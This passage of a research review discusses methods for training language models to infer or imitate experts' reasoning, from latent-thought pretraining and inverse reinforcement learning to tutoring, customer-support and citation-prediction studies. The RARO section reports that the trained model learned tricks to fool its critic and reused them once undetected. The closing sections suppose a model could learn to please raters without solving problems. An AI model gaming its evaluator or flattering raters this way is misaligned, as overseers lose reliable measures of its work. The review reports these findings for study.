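| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Inferred thoughts, mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Inferred thoughts, each with its own passage | 25.4% | 33.6% |

*Accuracy on competition-style problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K).*

The paper's abstract compares the method's score of 25.4% with the 5.7% scored by a model trained repeatedly on the same pages. The method also did better than training on about 17 times as much original text, which is more impressive.

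Ruan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the link between thoughts and passages. This explanation fits the GSM8K results, where keeping the two together added 13 points, better than the MATH results. In the fifth row, thoughts separated from the passages they explained still brought the MATH score to 22.4%, so most of the gain on that test may have come from training on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical explanations.

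### How much the stronger model contributed

GPT-4o-mini is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama, and the thoughts it inferred contain worked derivations. Distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's output, usually helps whether or not the output matches anything the original writer thought. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so its ability alone doesn't explain why inferred thoughts beat paraphrases with reasoning, but it could explain much of the rise from 5.7%.

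To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues developed a loop called BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts). GPT-4o-mini writes thoughts for 240 million tokens of text to get the small model started. The small model then works through another 1.92 billion tokens by itself:

1. It proposes four thoughts for each passage.
2. It gives each thought a weight, w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).
3. It picks one of the four at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
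4. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the passages and the chosen thoughts, and this copy proposes the thoughts in the next round.

A thought gets a high weight if it is plausible before anyone has seen the passage and makes the passage easy to predict. Dividing by q corrects for how readily the model proposes that thought in the first place. Suppose the passage reads "The angles of a hexagon add up to 720°", and three of the proposals have these invented probabilities:

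| Proposed thought | p(Z) | p(X given Z) | q(Z given X) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hexagon divides into four triangles of 180° each | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hexagons are common in nature | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| The next sentence will contain the number 720 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

If these were the only candidates, the model would pick the first about 78% of the time. The last one predicts the passage best, but the model would pick it only 7% of the time, because hardly anyone would think of it without having read the passage.

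MATH accuracy rose through the third round when the researchers showed each model a few worked examples, and through the fourth when they first trained each model further on MATH problems. The models also outperformed models trained on the original pages with the same amount of computation. Choosing from eight proposals worked better than choosing from four, two or one.

All these models relied on GPT-4o-mini at the start, so their lead over models trained on the original pages doesn't show that a small model could start without help. The improvement between rounds is better evidence of self-improvement, because GPT-4o-mini contributed nothing new after that. In a second experiment, the model read new pages in every round. It learned more when its latest version wrote the thoughts than when an earlier version kept writing them, and the gap grew in later rounds. So a model can improve its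 own inferred thoughts, at least for a few rounds on mathematical text.

Over successive rounds, the loop also lowered accuracy on GSM8K with a few worked examples, although accuracy stayed above that of models trained on the original pages. In one problem, 54 students are to form six equal groups for an activity that requires 12, and the task is to find how many more groups are needed. The fourth-round model divided 54 by 12 and eventually answered 2 instead of 6. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text had weakened the model's understanding of everyday language. The decline disappeared when they trained the models further on GSM8K problems.

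### Inferred thoughts on ordinary web pages

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried inferred thoughts on general web text. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web pages, plus up to 32 extra texts per page written by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the simplest version, the extra texts were paraphrases scattered among the other documents. In the second, the team joined all the paraphrases of a page to the original to make one long "megadoc". In the third, they cut the page into pieces and inserted an inferred thought at every cut.

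They tested how well each model predicted new web pages, which contained no inserted thoughts. They converted the improvement into *data efficiency*, which is how many times as much real text an ordinary model would need to do equally well. If L₀ is the ordinary model's loss and L₁ the new model's, then

data efficiency = ((L₀ − 1.89) / (L₁ − 1.89))^(1/0.23)

The constants come from earlier measurements of how loss falls as data grows. Scattered paraphrases lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, for a data efficiency of 1.48. Data efficiency was 1.64 with joined paraphrases and 1.80 with inserted thoughts.

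Joining the paraphrases added no new content but produced half the improvement from 1.48 to 1.80, so some of the benefit of inserted thoughts may come from keeping related text together, whatever the thoughts contain. Kim and colleagues also found that megadocs allowed about five times as many training steps before the model began to overfit.

The researchers worried more about distillation with inferred thoughts than with paraphrases, since Llama 3.1 8B is so much stronger than the models it was helping. If the extra texts only helped weak models catch up, stronger ones should benefit less. But a model five times larger benefited more, though it was still far smaller than Llama. In an earlier experiment they cite, Llama 3.1 8B learned more from a set of articles by training on its own paraphrases than by rereading the articles. A version of Llama with one billion parameters was too weak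 to write useful paraphrases. A model may therefore need to be quite capable before it can teach itself this way.

### Reasoning toward an expert's answers

The second approach lets the model reason freely and evaluates only its answer, instead of writing thoughts for a finished text. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goal or score that an expert's behavior appears to maximize. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the score and looks for behavior that maximizes it.

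Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, developed a version for language models called RARO. Ideally, training would directly raise the probability that the model π gives the expert's answer a to a question q. But a model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning z, so this probability is a sum over all of them:

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q), summed over every possible z

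Nobody can calculate this sum, because even a short chain has an astronomical number of possible wordings. RARO therefore learns a score r for answers and trains the model to get high scores without moving too far from where it started. In theory, the best model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(a | q) × exp(r(a, q) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets how strongly it holds the trained model back. With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 points more than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to it as before. The score itself comes from comparison: training raises it for the expert's answers and lowers it for the model's.

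In practice, the same language model also acts as a critic that does the scoring. The critic reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. It gets a reward for picking correctly, and the answering model gets one when the critic picks its answer by mistake. Both get a partial reward for a tie. If the critic gets 0.55 for a tie, declaring one is better than guessing between two equally good answers, which gets it 0.5 on average.

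The answering model also learned tricks that led the critic to misjudge its answers, and it reused old tricks once the critic could no longer detect them. Cai and colleagues therefore took half of the critic's training cases from a store of past answers. Without this store, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

| Task | Starting model | Trained to copy expert answers | RARO | Trained with an answer checker |
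|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

*Countdown asks for a way to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. The Countdown model has 1.5 billion adjustable values and the other two have 7 billion.*

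RARO's lead on DeepMath is smaller than it appears in the table, because another method that used no answer checker reached 49.3%. On Countdown, RARO nearly matched reinforcement learning with a checker. The RARO model learned to try a combination and go back if the total was too high, which the model trained to copy answers did not do. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096.

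GPT-5 wrote the "expert" answers for Countdown. The critic received only the answers, so nothing in the training pushed the model to solve the puzzles the way GPT-5 had.

The poetry result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 was the sole judge, and it chose the model's poem only a quarter of the time. The model's performance also fluctuated during training.

Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to recover what the expert was aiming for, which would make it a way to learn standards of evaluation. The critic in Cai and colleagues' study did learn something reusable. When it chose among 16 answers that a small model wrote to each DeepMath problem, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. But the researchers found it hard to extract a stable, readable list of criteria from the critic, whose preferences could change greatly during training. A person could therefore learn little from it about what makes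 a poem good.

Cai and colleagues also tested a simple version of the first approach, in which the small model itself wrote an explanation for each expert answer and then trained on both. On Countdown it reached 12.5%, far below the 40.7% from training on the answers alone. They suspect that the model was too weak to write useful explanations. Unlike BoLT, this version had no help from a stronger model at the start and no way to choose among several explanations. On DeepMath, however, explanations raised a larger model's accuracy from 42.3% to 48.6%.

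### Where copying the expert works as well

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method that learns a reward from expert solutions that include the written reasoning as well as the answers. People wrote the solutions for GSM8K, while language models wrote those for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MedReason, a set of medical questions. Doctors checked the quality of the MedReason solutions.

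The critic learns to distinguish good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added. Comparing the model's answers with the expert's is a form of outcome supervision, much like using an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external verifier.

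| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 48.5 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

*Accuracy in percent after training to copy the expert solutions (first number) and after training with the learned reward (second number). The critic here scores only the end of each solution.*

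The learned reward beat copying in seven of the nine comparisons, but only the gains on GSM8K were large. On the other two tests, it scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher than copying in four comparisons, and 1.9 and 3.9 points lower in the other two. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the two methods did roughly equally well there. This may be because academic and medical questions depend more on facts. An expert's solution can teach the model a missing fact directly, whereas a reward can only make the model more likely to use what it has already learned.

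The team also trained critics that scored every token. Training with them was less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at only 38.4% accuracy on GSM8K. They were better at finding mistakes. When the researchers put one error into a correct solution, the best critic's score dropped most sharply within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The abstract's higher figure of 86.1% allows a margin of seven tokens, and chance would reach 56% with that margin. The inserted errors were also simple, such as a changed number or a swapped plus and minus sign. An error in a plausible medical argument would probably be harder to find.

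### Two rules behind the same decisions

All these methods face an *identification problem*: different reasoning can produce exactly the same record. Suppose a bank's files list each applicant's income, the loan they wanted and the loan officer's decision. Every loan so far has run for ten years. The officer might approve a loan if the yearly repayment is at most 20% of the applicant's income, or might approve it if the whole loan is at most twice the income. Leaving interest aside, a ten-year loan of size L costs L/10 a year, and

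L/10 ≤ 0.2 × income exactly when L ≤ 2 × income

The two rules therefore agree on every ten-year loan, but they can disagree when the bank introduces a twenty-year loan.

| Loan | Income | Years | Repayment rule | Loan-size rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | $50,000 | 10 | 16% of income: approve | 1.6 times income: approve |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | 10 | 15% of income: approve | 1.5 times income: approve |
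| $100,000 | $40,000 | 10 | 25% of income: refuse | 2.5 times income: refuse |
| $120,000 | $50,000 | 20 | 12% of income: approve | 2.4 times income: refuse |

Suppose a model is used to infer the thought behind the officer's decisions. Both rules predict every ten-year decision perfectly, so p(X | Z) is 1 for each. If the model initially assigns the repayment rule three times the probability of the other rule, that ratio will be the same after a thousand ten-year loans. RARO's critic could not distinguish the rules either, because both lead to the same answers. A single decision on the twenty-year loan would show which rule the officer uses, as would asking the officer.

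The model's initial preference may still be a sensible guess. Many loan officers have explained their reasoning in writing, and if most of them look at repayments, this one probably does too. This assumption would help a model infer ordinary reasoning but mislead it about an expert whose judgment is unusual.

A model can also fail to separate different kinds of reasoning when the record does show them. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, trained language models on worked solutions to six kinds of task, such as sorting a list or adding long numbers. Each task had several possible procedures, and the written steps showed which one the solution followed. The researchers then added a hidden variable z that was meant to represent the procedure. The standard training loss for such a variable has two parts:

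loss = (loss in predicting the solution, given z) + (information cost of z)

The information penalty measures how much more the finished solution reveals about z than the problem alone does. Suppose half of the solutions add a list from the left and half from the right, and everything else follows from that choice. A model that ignores z can predict the direction only at chance, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its loss, but its information penalty is zero. A model that uses z predicts the solution perfectly, but its information penalty is 0.69. The totals are equal, and the original model already predicts solutions without z, so training does not favor a switch to using it.

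In the experiments, the model often ignored z when trained with the standard loss, even though its internal activity contained enough information for a simple classifier to identify the procedure. Altabaa and Lafferty then changed the loss to measure the prediction error as a fraction of the original model's error. In the example, the loss is now 1 if the model ignores z and still 0.69 if it uses z. They also gave more weight to tokens that the original model predicted poorly, since those are often where procedures diverge. With these changes, z came to represent the procedures, and the same value of z tended to produce the same procedure on different problems.

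The researchers could confirm this because they knew which procedure each solution followed and had kept those labels out of the training. A real expert's files have no such labels. The method also used written steps, whereas the loan officer left only "approve" or "refuse".

BoLT does not have quite the same problem, since its thoughts are written in words and the model clearly uses them. When Ruan and colleagues had the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts reason in ordinary text instead of the format reserved for thoughts, its MATH accuracy fell from 25.4% to 20.3%. But a thought can help the model even if the writer of the text never had it.

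### Useful reasoning and the expert's own

Ruan and colleagues print some examples of thoughts of this kind. One web page, from a homework site, has a problem about finding the price of a dryer when a washer and dryer cost $659 together and the washer costs $91 less than the dryer. The person who answered worked out the correct price, $375. In the first round of BoLT, the model's inferred thought contained a subtraction error that led to $380. In the second, it gave the washer's price, $284, and included a comment about shoes and utensils. The thought was correct by the fourth round. The earlier versions can hardly be what the person was thinking, yet training on sets of thoughts that included such mistakes improved the model from one round to the next.

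Another page was a log from Rubi, a program that solves integrals by applying numbered rules. GPT-4o-mini generated a thought that the integral might need numerical methods or special functions, but the log contained an exact formula made of ordinary functions, which Rubi had found in five steps. Because a program had produced the answer, there was no human train of thought to recover.

The evidence so far therefore shows that inferred reasoning can help a model solve problems, but not that it matches the expert's reasoning. The gains on mathematics are large, and some also occur with self-training, so they do not all come from a stronger teacher. However, the studies measured accuracy, prediction of text and success with a judge, and none compared an inferred thought with a record of what a human expert was thinking. Altabaa and Lafferty came closest, but they used artificial procedures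 that they had chosen themselves.

A direct test would be to record experts thinking aloud while they work, have a model infer their reasoning from the finished work alone, and compare its inferences with the recordings. The most informative cases would be those where several lines of reasoning lead to the same result. Even a good model would fail where the expert relied on a fact that the text does not reveal.

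Whether the inferred reasoning must match the expert's own depends on what it is for. A student who wants to find the price of a dryer can learn from any correct derivation, but a bank that wants to know how its loan officer would treat a twenty-year loan needs the rule the officer actually uses.

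## Tutors and support agents whose conversations trained a model

A conversation contains many decisions in order, each with what the other person said before and after it, whereas a loan file contains one decision and nothing about what followed. When a customer can't log in, for example, the support agent's report might read "login problem, resolved". The chat would show that the agent first asked about caps lock, heard that it was off, and then asked when the customer had last changed the password. The questions show which facts the agent wanted before choosing a fix, and the answers show whether each guess was right. Chats also preserve wrong guesses and how the agent recovered from them, which finished reports usually omit.

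A report therefore gives a learner a single situation s and action a, while a chat gives a sequence:

s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃, …

In a conversation, each new situation results partly from the action before it. Researchers have used records of conversations to pass on the skills of mathematics teachers and customer support agents.

### A teaching guide written from 320 conversations

In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 700 excerpts from online mathematics lessons for American children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Experienced teachers then wrote the reply they would have given. In one excerpt, the tutor says that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil answers that 10 are left. The tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. The teacher also praises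 the try, then suggests drawing the 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike eats.

Wang and colleagues also used cognitive task analysis, the structured interviewing tried on surgeons, to find out how experts choose a reply. They developed a three-step guide with two teachers and checked it with two more. The tutor infers the type of error, picks a strategy and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Each step has a list of options, such as guessing or carelessness for the error, and giving a hint or simplifying the question for the strategy.

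In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho, Russell Funk, Alok Gupta and Mochen Yang tested whether GPT-4o could write a better guide from the conversations alone. Without training the model further, they put 320 excerpts into its prompt, with both the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it what decisions experts make before replying. Its guide had eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations with a limit of three steps.

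In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to pupils' mistakes in 122 other conversations. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics, about 90 for each guide, studied three worked examples and then replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 on usefulness and caring. In the first experiment, it also scored how human they sounded.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over having no guide | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
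|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Drawn from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Written from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Written from conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

*Average scores. A negative number in the last column means that the novices scored higher than the experts.*

The eight-step guide beat the interview guide by 0.246 points in the first experiment and narrowed the gap between novices and experts by a further 0.517 points in the second. The clearest gain in both experiments was in caring, with differences of 0.448 and 0.818. The differences in usefulness, 0.170 in the first experiment and roughly 0.2 in the second, were not statistically significant.

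### Praise and good teaching

Cho and colleagues suggest that the eight-step guide did well on caring because it begins and ends with encouragement and its instruction to "acknowledge the student's effort" is easy to follow. About 60% of the replies by novices who used it opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations. In the interview guide, encouragement is one item in a long list of strategies.

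But opening with praise hardly distinguishes experts from novices in these records, since Wang and colleagues found the novices' replies by searching for stock phrases such as "Good try".

A trial with real pupils gives another reason for doubt. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used the method developed from the interviews to build a tool that suggests replies to tutors during lessons. They gave it to about half of 783 tutors, chosen at random. The share of lessons in which the pupil passed a short final test rose from 62% to 66%. Among tutors with low ratings, it rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!", which the researchers class as a low-quality strategy. Pupils' ratings of how much their tutor cared did not change.

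The trial shows that teaching can improve while generic praise declines, but not that praise is harmful, because it didn't test the effect of praise by itself. Nobody has yet run such a trial with the guide that GPT-4o wrote from conversations.

### GPT-4o as the judge

GPT-4o wrote the guide, wrote the replies in the first experiment and scored them all. To check the scores, Cho and colleagues had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. With only 40 replies, the true figure for usefulness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. GPT-4o therefore judged tone better than teaching. A different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave similar results when it rescored the replies, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own writing probably does not explain the results.

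GPT-4o's scores for the experts' own replies are more puzzling. It scored them only about 0.04 points above its own unguided replies, and 0.675 below those it wrote with the eight-step guide. In the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, teachers compared replies with the novices' originals on a scale from −2 to 2, and gave the experts an average of 1.02 and the best model 0.84.

Newer models may explain part of this reversal, but Cho and colleagues also changed the definition of usefulness to favor replies that let pupils correct themselves. One expert in the dataset answered a pupil who thought 15 − 6 was 11 by counting down from 15 to 9. That reply teaches a method but gives away the answer, so it would probably lose points under the new definition. A guide can therefore score higher than the experts under it without containing more of their judgment.

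### Whether the experts failed to explain themselves

Cho and colleagues interpret their results as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. The interview guide is a poor test of that view because it is a set of categories with no guidance on when to choose each one. The experts had supplied that information separately, by recording their choices for individual excerpts, but Cho and colleagues tested the guide without those records.

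When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experts' choices for each excerpt, its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.83. Random choices from the same lists lowered it to 0.26. GPT-4 scored 0.84 when it made its own choices before replying, so the categories were useful even without the experts' choices.

Cho and colleagues' own checks also weaken the comparison between models and people. They gave GPT-4o tips from two university websites on correcting students, neither set specific to mathematics. Replies written with these tips scored about the same overall as replies written with the eight-step guide. The guide's replies scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than those written with the two sets of tips, but one set of tips did better on caring. People wrote these tips, so people can evidently put advice of this quality into words when they set out to.

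It is also uncertain how much the conversations contributed. They clearly helped GPT-4o. Guides based on one to three conversations led to unstable scores, near or below those of the experts, while guides based on many led to consistently higher ones. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o learned how experts decide rather than just copying their style, although a style can also take several examples to learn. When they repeated the whole first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guides written from conversations did not score significantly higher than the guide written without them. These models may have already learned most of the information about tutoring in the excerpts. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, did better with the interview guide than with any guide it wrote itself.

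### What the novices' replies added

Each excerpt showed GPT-4o two replies to the same mistake, only one of them from an expert. A model that sees only experts' replies can't tell which features reflect expertise, because experts also do many things that every tutor does. In the pair about the cookies, both tutors praise the pupil but only the expert suggests a drawing, so the drawing is more likely than the praise to reflect expertise.

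GPT-4o did not apply this contrast very strictly, since it made praise a separate step. Its instructions were to look at both kinds of reply and extract the experts' thinking, not to list only the differences. Cho and colleagues did not test a guide written from the experts' replies alone, so their experiments cannot show how much the novices' replies helped.

Some of the differences between the experts' and novices' replies may also come from the experts' extra time and instructions. The novices were replying during a live lesson, while the experts wrote later and had instructions to make the replies more useful and caring. Recording both groups in live lessons would avoid this, but the two groups would rarely face the same mistake after the same conversation.

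Developers can also create the contrast artificially. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to imitate tutors in general, then pairing its replies with those of one tutor. A second model learns to prefer the tutor's replies, and so learns how that tutor differs from the average. This captures the tutor's style, whether or not it is good for pupils.

### Support agents with a model's suggestions

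The experts in the tutoring dataset wrote their replies after the lessons, so no pupil responded to those replies. Customer support chats include the customer's reaction, and companies often record whether the problem was solved.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. The company introduced a system that read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

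The system was a version of GPT-3 with further training on past chats, and its developers used several signals besides the transcripts:

- labels for the outcome of each chat, including whether the agent resolved the problem and how long it took;
- extra weight on chats by top performers;
- further training to favor replies that showed empathy and pointed to suitable documents, and to limit unprofessional language.

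A simple example with invented numbers shows what the extra weight can do. Suppose top performers handle 20% of the chats and ask a question before suggesting a fix in 80% of them, while other agents do so in 30% of theirs. Plain imitation would learn to ask first with a probability of

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

so its most likely reply would be an immediate fix. If each top performer's chat counts three times, the probability becomes

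(3 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.51

and asking first becomes the most likely reply. The models fitted to clinicians' ratings had no such help in telling good judgment from bad.

### Gains for novices and for the best agents

Agents received the system at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people were available to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in performance with the change over the same months among agents who did not have the system. If one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 solved problems an hour while similar agents without the system go from 2.0 to 2.2, the system's estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour.

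Managers chose which agents got the model first, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers adjusted for each agent's usual performance and experience, and found similar effects in a small pilot where the company chose users at random.

On average, the system raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction both fell slightly. Less experienced agents also gained more, and those with two months in the job and access to the system performed as well as agents with more than six months and no access.

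The system helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. One would expect this from a model that draws on many people's experience. A single agent may rarely see a question about wages withheld for child support, but thousands of agents together see enough to provide examples.

### Evidence that the best agents' practices spread

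The first version of the paper, from 2023, argued that novices improved because the system captured and spread the behavior of the most productive agents. A 2024 revision says only that such systems may be able to do this.

Part of the evidence comes from the wording of the chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to measure how similar the chats were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the system, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' chats stayed at about 0.55. With it, the similarity rose to 0.61, and low-skilled agents changed their writing more than high-skilled agents did. For comparison, high-skilled agents' own chats from before and after the system's introduction had a similarity of 0.67.

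This shift fits the claim, but all the agents received suggestions from the same system, so they would have become more alike even if its style had come from somewhere else. The researchers also measured overall similarity rather than particular habits. Top agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, and counting such questions in novices' chats would have tested the claim more directly.

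The system's outages provide better evidence of learning. When it stopped working for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The effect was larger after several months of use and appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some agents had learned something they could use without help.

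None of this isolates how much the top performers contributed. Novices might have gained as much from a system that weighted every agent's chats equally, or from the links to documents alone. Finding out would require comparing the system with those versions.

A later experiment found a similar pattern among support agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of Alibaba's agents an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. Weaker agents improved the most. For the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents used the assistant less than others, so overreliance is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how they switched between simultaneous chats.

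The best agents' decline could also affect later models. At the American company, top performers followed more of the suggestions over time, and their chats went back into the training data. If they stop working out their own solutions, the system will have fewer new ones to learn from.

### Which consequences a conversation records

A customer's or pupil's response during a chat may not show whether the chat helped. At Alibaba, the assistant raised customers' ratings on average but did not change how many returned with the same problem within three days. A model trained on ratings could therefore learn to please customers without solving more of their problems. In tutoring, a pupil's next answer may be right because the tutor has just revealed it.

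A single outcome label for a chat of about 40 minutes also doesn't show which step mattered, as with final answers in mathematics. The label depends, too, on how hard the question was. Agents resolve forgotten passwords quickly, and a model could mistake the phrases they use in those chats for the cause of the success.

When the reaction is missing, researchers can try to predict it. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a method in which language models write several possible replies to a pupil. Another model estimates whether the pupil would answer correctly after each reply, and the tutoring model learns to prefer replies that score well on this estimate and on a list of teaching criteria. The method's success depends on how well the predictions match real pupils' answers. Copying tutors' conversations without such a signal also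 has risks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites evidence that training on dialogues between students and tutors can make a model less factual and worse at reasoning.

### What the transcripts leave out

Transcripts can also leave out what the expert was looking at. In 158 of the 280 excerpts that Cho and colleagues had available for testing, nobody could work out the full problem from the text. Tutors had often put the problem on a shared whiteboard that the transcript did not include. A support agent may also be looking at the customer's account or a technical manual in another window. This material is hidden from a model that learns from the transcript, even when both people in the conversation could see it.

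Earlier meetings are also missing. A tutor who knows that a pupil gives up easily may simplify a question for that pupil but leave it unchanged for another. The two replies would look inconsistent if the model's input included only the last few messages. *Tutor CoPilot* tested its system with between 5 and 10 messages of context. Tutors preferred the suggestions based on more of the conversation, but the context was limited to protect pupils' privacy.

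A transcript also contains little of the expert's intermediate reasoning. A tutor might ask "How did you get that?" to find the pupil's mistake, or ask it in the same words to make the pupil notice the mistake. Wang and colleagues had to ask the experts what they intended.

Finally, each live conversation contains only the reply the expert sent. If a tutor gives a hint, the transcript does not show whether a worked example would have been nearly as good or much worse. The novices' replies add a second option for each mistake, but the experts rewrote them without scoring them. To learn how experts rank possible replies, researchers have to ask them to compare several.

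## Judging research proposals

Researchers have to judge a proposal before anyone knows how the work would turn out. The finished paper shows which idea its authors pursued, but not which ideas they dropped or why this one seemed worth a year of their time. There is also no correct answer to check their choice against.

Scientists leave evidence of what they think of other people's research. They cite some papers and ignore others, choose between two proposals when asked, and comment on drafts. Researchers have recently used all three kinds of evidence to train or test language models.

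### Predicting which paper gets more citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published through 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has many more citations. A model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and training compares each answer with others to the same question, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

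The test presents every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
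| Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

*Accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion adjustable values. It trained only on citations.*

Without this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained model's lead is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers and worse on mathematics and physics.

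Some of the improvement in smaller models has little to do with science. The smallest model started at 5.3%, far below chance, so it must usually have chosen between papers by their order. Learning to ignore the order would have raised its score a lot. This matters less for the 30-billion-parameter model, which started at 69.7%.

The training also carried over between fields. A version of the larger model trained only on computer science pairs improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, so it must have learned more than which topics are popular in computer science.

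An earlier project, *TastyBench* (2025), tested whether leading models could predict how quickly papers gather citations, and they did badly. Newer models may explain part of Tong and colleagues' better results. Their choice of pairs probably helped too, since they used only pairs with a large gap in citations, which are easier to predict.

### What else citations measure

A paper can attract citations because its author is famous or its topic is fashionable. To check for both, Tong and colleagues tested the models on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and on 245 pairs that a text-comparison method had matched closely by topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so fame and broad topic can't explain all of the gain.

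They leave other explanations open. A professor's dataset that hundreds of laboratories use may collect more citations than the same professor's difficult proof. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model compares a new training algorithm with a method for generating training data and picks the algorithm because algorithms stay useful for longer. This is a sensible forecast of use, but it has no bearing on whether either paper is correct.

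The result on reviewers' scores is the best evidence that the model learned something about quality. But clear writing and a fashionable topic can raise reviewers' scores as well as citation counts. A model can also predict preferences accurately for the wrong reasons, as the simulated robots' reward models did.

A more basic difficulty with using this model to judge proposals is that the abstract of a finished paper usually reports the results. By the time a method is known to have beaten its rivals, the riskiest part of the project is over, and somebody choosing a project doesn't have those results.

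*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the real decision, because the model has to judge whether a method would work before anyone spends time and computing power on it. The benchmark consists of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the same conference, ICLR, and labeled with reviewers' scores for soundness. However, the reviewers had read the full papers, so their scores may reflect results that the proposals leave out. Soundness is also only part of what makes research worth doing, since a sound study can answer an unimportant question.

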